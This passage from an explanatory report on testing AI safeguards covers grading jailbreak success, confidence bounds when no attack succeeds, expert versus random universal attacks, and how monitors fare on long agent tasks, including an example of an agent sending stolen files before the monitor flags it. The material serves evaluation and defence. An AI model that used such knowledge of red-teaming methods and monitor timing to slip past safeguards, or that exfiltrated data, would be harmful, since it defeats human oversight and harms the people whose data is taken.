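A model can refuse part of a request, leave out the crucial step or give advice that doesn't work. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. These grades reflect how much a safeguard reduces an answer's usefulness, but their average can be misleading. Ten vague answers graded 0.1 have the same average as nine refusals and one complete set of instructions, even though the complete instructions could be far more dangerous.

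*AI Security Leaderboard* uses cut-offs instead. An answer counts only if it complies with the request, stays relevant and contains at least half of the harmful content on a prepared list. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a subject. People checked 600 answers and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes.

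Those errors make the 75 per cent bar much higher than it sounds. If an attack's true success rate is *t*, the graders would measure

$$m=0.764\,t+0.023\,(1-t)$$

An attack that really worked on 80 per cent of requests would score about 62 per cent and would not count as universal. To score 75 per cent, it would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests. These figures are rough because the error rates differ between subjects. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have undercounted, but argues that the errors don't affect how the models compare.

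Neither grading method establishes how much an answer would help someone cause harm, since the same information might be easy to find with a search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure harmful capability uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the system. That would be the most relevant measure, but it requires studies with people, which are slow, and for the most dangerous subjects researchers can use only harmless stand-ins. For routine tests, the tester can report the full spread of grades and have experts read the highest-graded answers.

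### What zero failures can tell you

A good safeguard may survive every attempt in a test, but its failure rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest *p* that would still give this result 5 per cent of the time comes from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

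If a tester tries to bypass the safeguard 300 times and never succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. This is a weak guarantee, because at a rate of 1 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the tester would need to make 300,000 attempts without a success.

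Near-duplicate attempts weaken the bound. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 to 4 per cent. *AI Security Leaderboard* similarly counts each variation on one idea as less than a full success when it estimates the cost of finding an attack.

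The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. FAR.AI tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random from more than 100 million and found none that were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If that sample represented the whole pool, up to 0.3 per cent of the pool, or about 300,000 combinations, could still be universal.

An expert would find universal combinations faster than random search would. Against Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model that did poorly, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 that one experienced tester put together. Even if every random attack fails, that result therefore places no useful limit on what a skilled person could do.

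### Long conversations and agents

*AI Security Leaderboard* reports tests that use one main message, at most a scripted follow-up, and no agents. For longer interactions, testers should count whole tasks, both harmful and harmless, because a monitor with a low error rate on single messages can still stop most long tasks. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping an agent at each step, it will stop 87 per cent of harmless 200-step tasks.

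For an agent, the monitor's timing also matters. Suppose the monitor flags 95 of 100 harmful runs, but in 40 of those the agent has already sent the stolen files. The monitor then prevented the theft in only 55 runs. A useful test would record whether the flag came before the first irreversible action.

Steering also needs testing in long conversations, because small changes can build up over thousands of tokens. A developer could place the same harmful request early, midway and late in otherwise ordinary conversations, then compare refusal rates. Harmless versions of those conversations would show whether the model still retains earlier instructions and completes its tasks. There is no agreed standard yet for how long these conversations should be or how a simulated attacker should behave in them.

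### When to test again

A model update can invalidate any of the three claims. The SAE or probe was trained on the old model's activations, so in the new model the feature may activate differently, steering may have a different effect, and attackers may find different gaps. Average results can hide such changes. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal attacks that FAR.AI's expert found fell from 10 to 0 in biology but stayed similar or rose in each of the other four subjects.

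After each update, a developer can rerun a fixed set of prompts and compare the readings before paying for another round of attacks. The set has to be large enough to reveal a meaningful change. If a probe's miss rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, a test with 100 attacks would find about 5 misses before and 10 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attacks, misses would rise from about 50 to 100, which chance would be very unlikely to explain.

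Developers also need to retest even when the model hasn't changed. In earlier guidance, the AI Security Institute lists new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend testing continuously and fixing any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. They stress that the one-month deadline is arbitrary. A month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers or a few days.

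### How much to publish

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers show outside reviewers why they think their safeguards are sufficient, and publish that reasoning, with sensitive details removed if necessary. It also argues that measurable thresholds would make release decisions more transparent. Readers can judge these decisions better if the developer set the threshold before seeing the results.

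FAR.AI's disclosure practice is a reasonable model. It published its overall results and scoring method but left out details that would help someone repeat the successful attacks. It gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can ask for a copy of that report.

The developer of a feature-based safeguard can safely publish the claim being tested, the number and kind of attempts to bypass the safeguard, the testers' access and working time, the grading rules and their error rates, and how much the safeguard degrades service for ordinary users. The steering vectors, exact thresholds and successful prompts should be shared only with the reviewers. Because the public then cannot check the result directly, the reviewers need enough access to repeat the test and the freedom to report a failure. The developer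 can still publish how often testers with full knowledge of the safeguard bypassed it, because that figure alone does not help anyone else do so.
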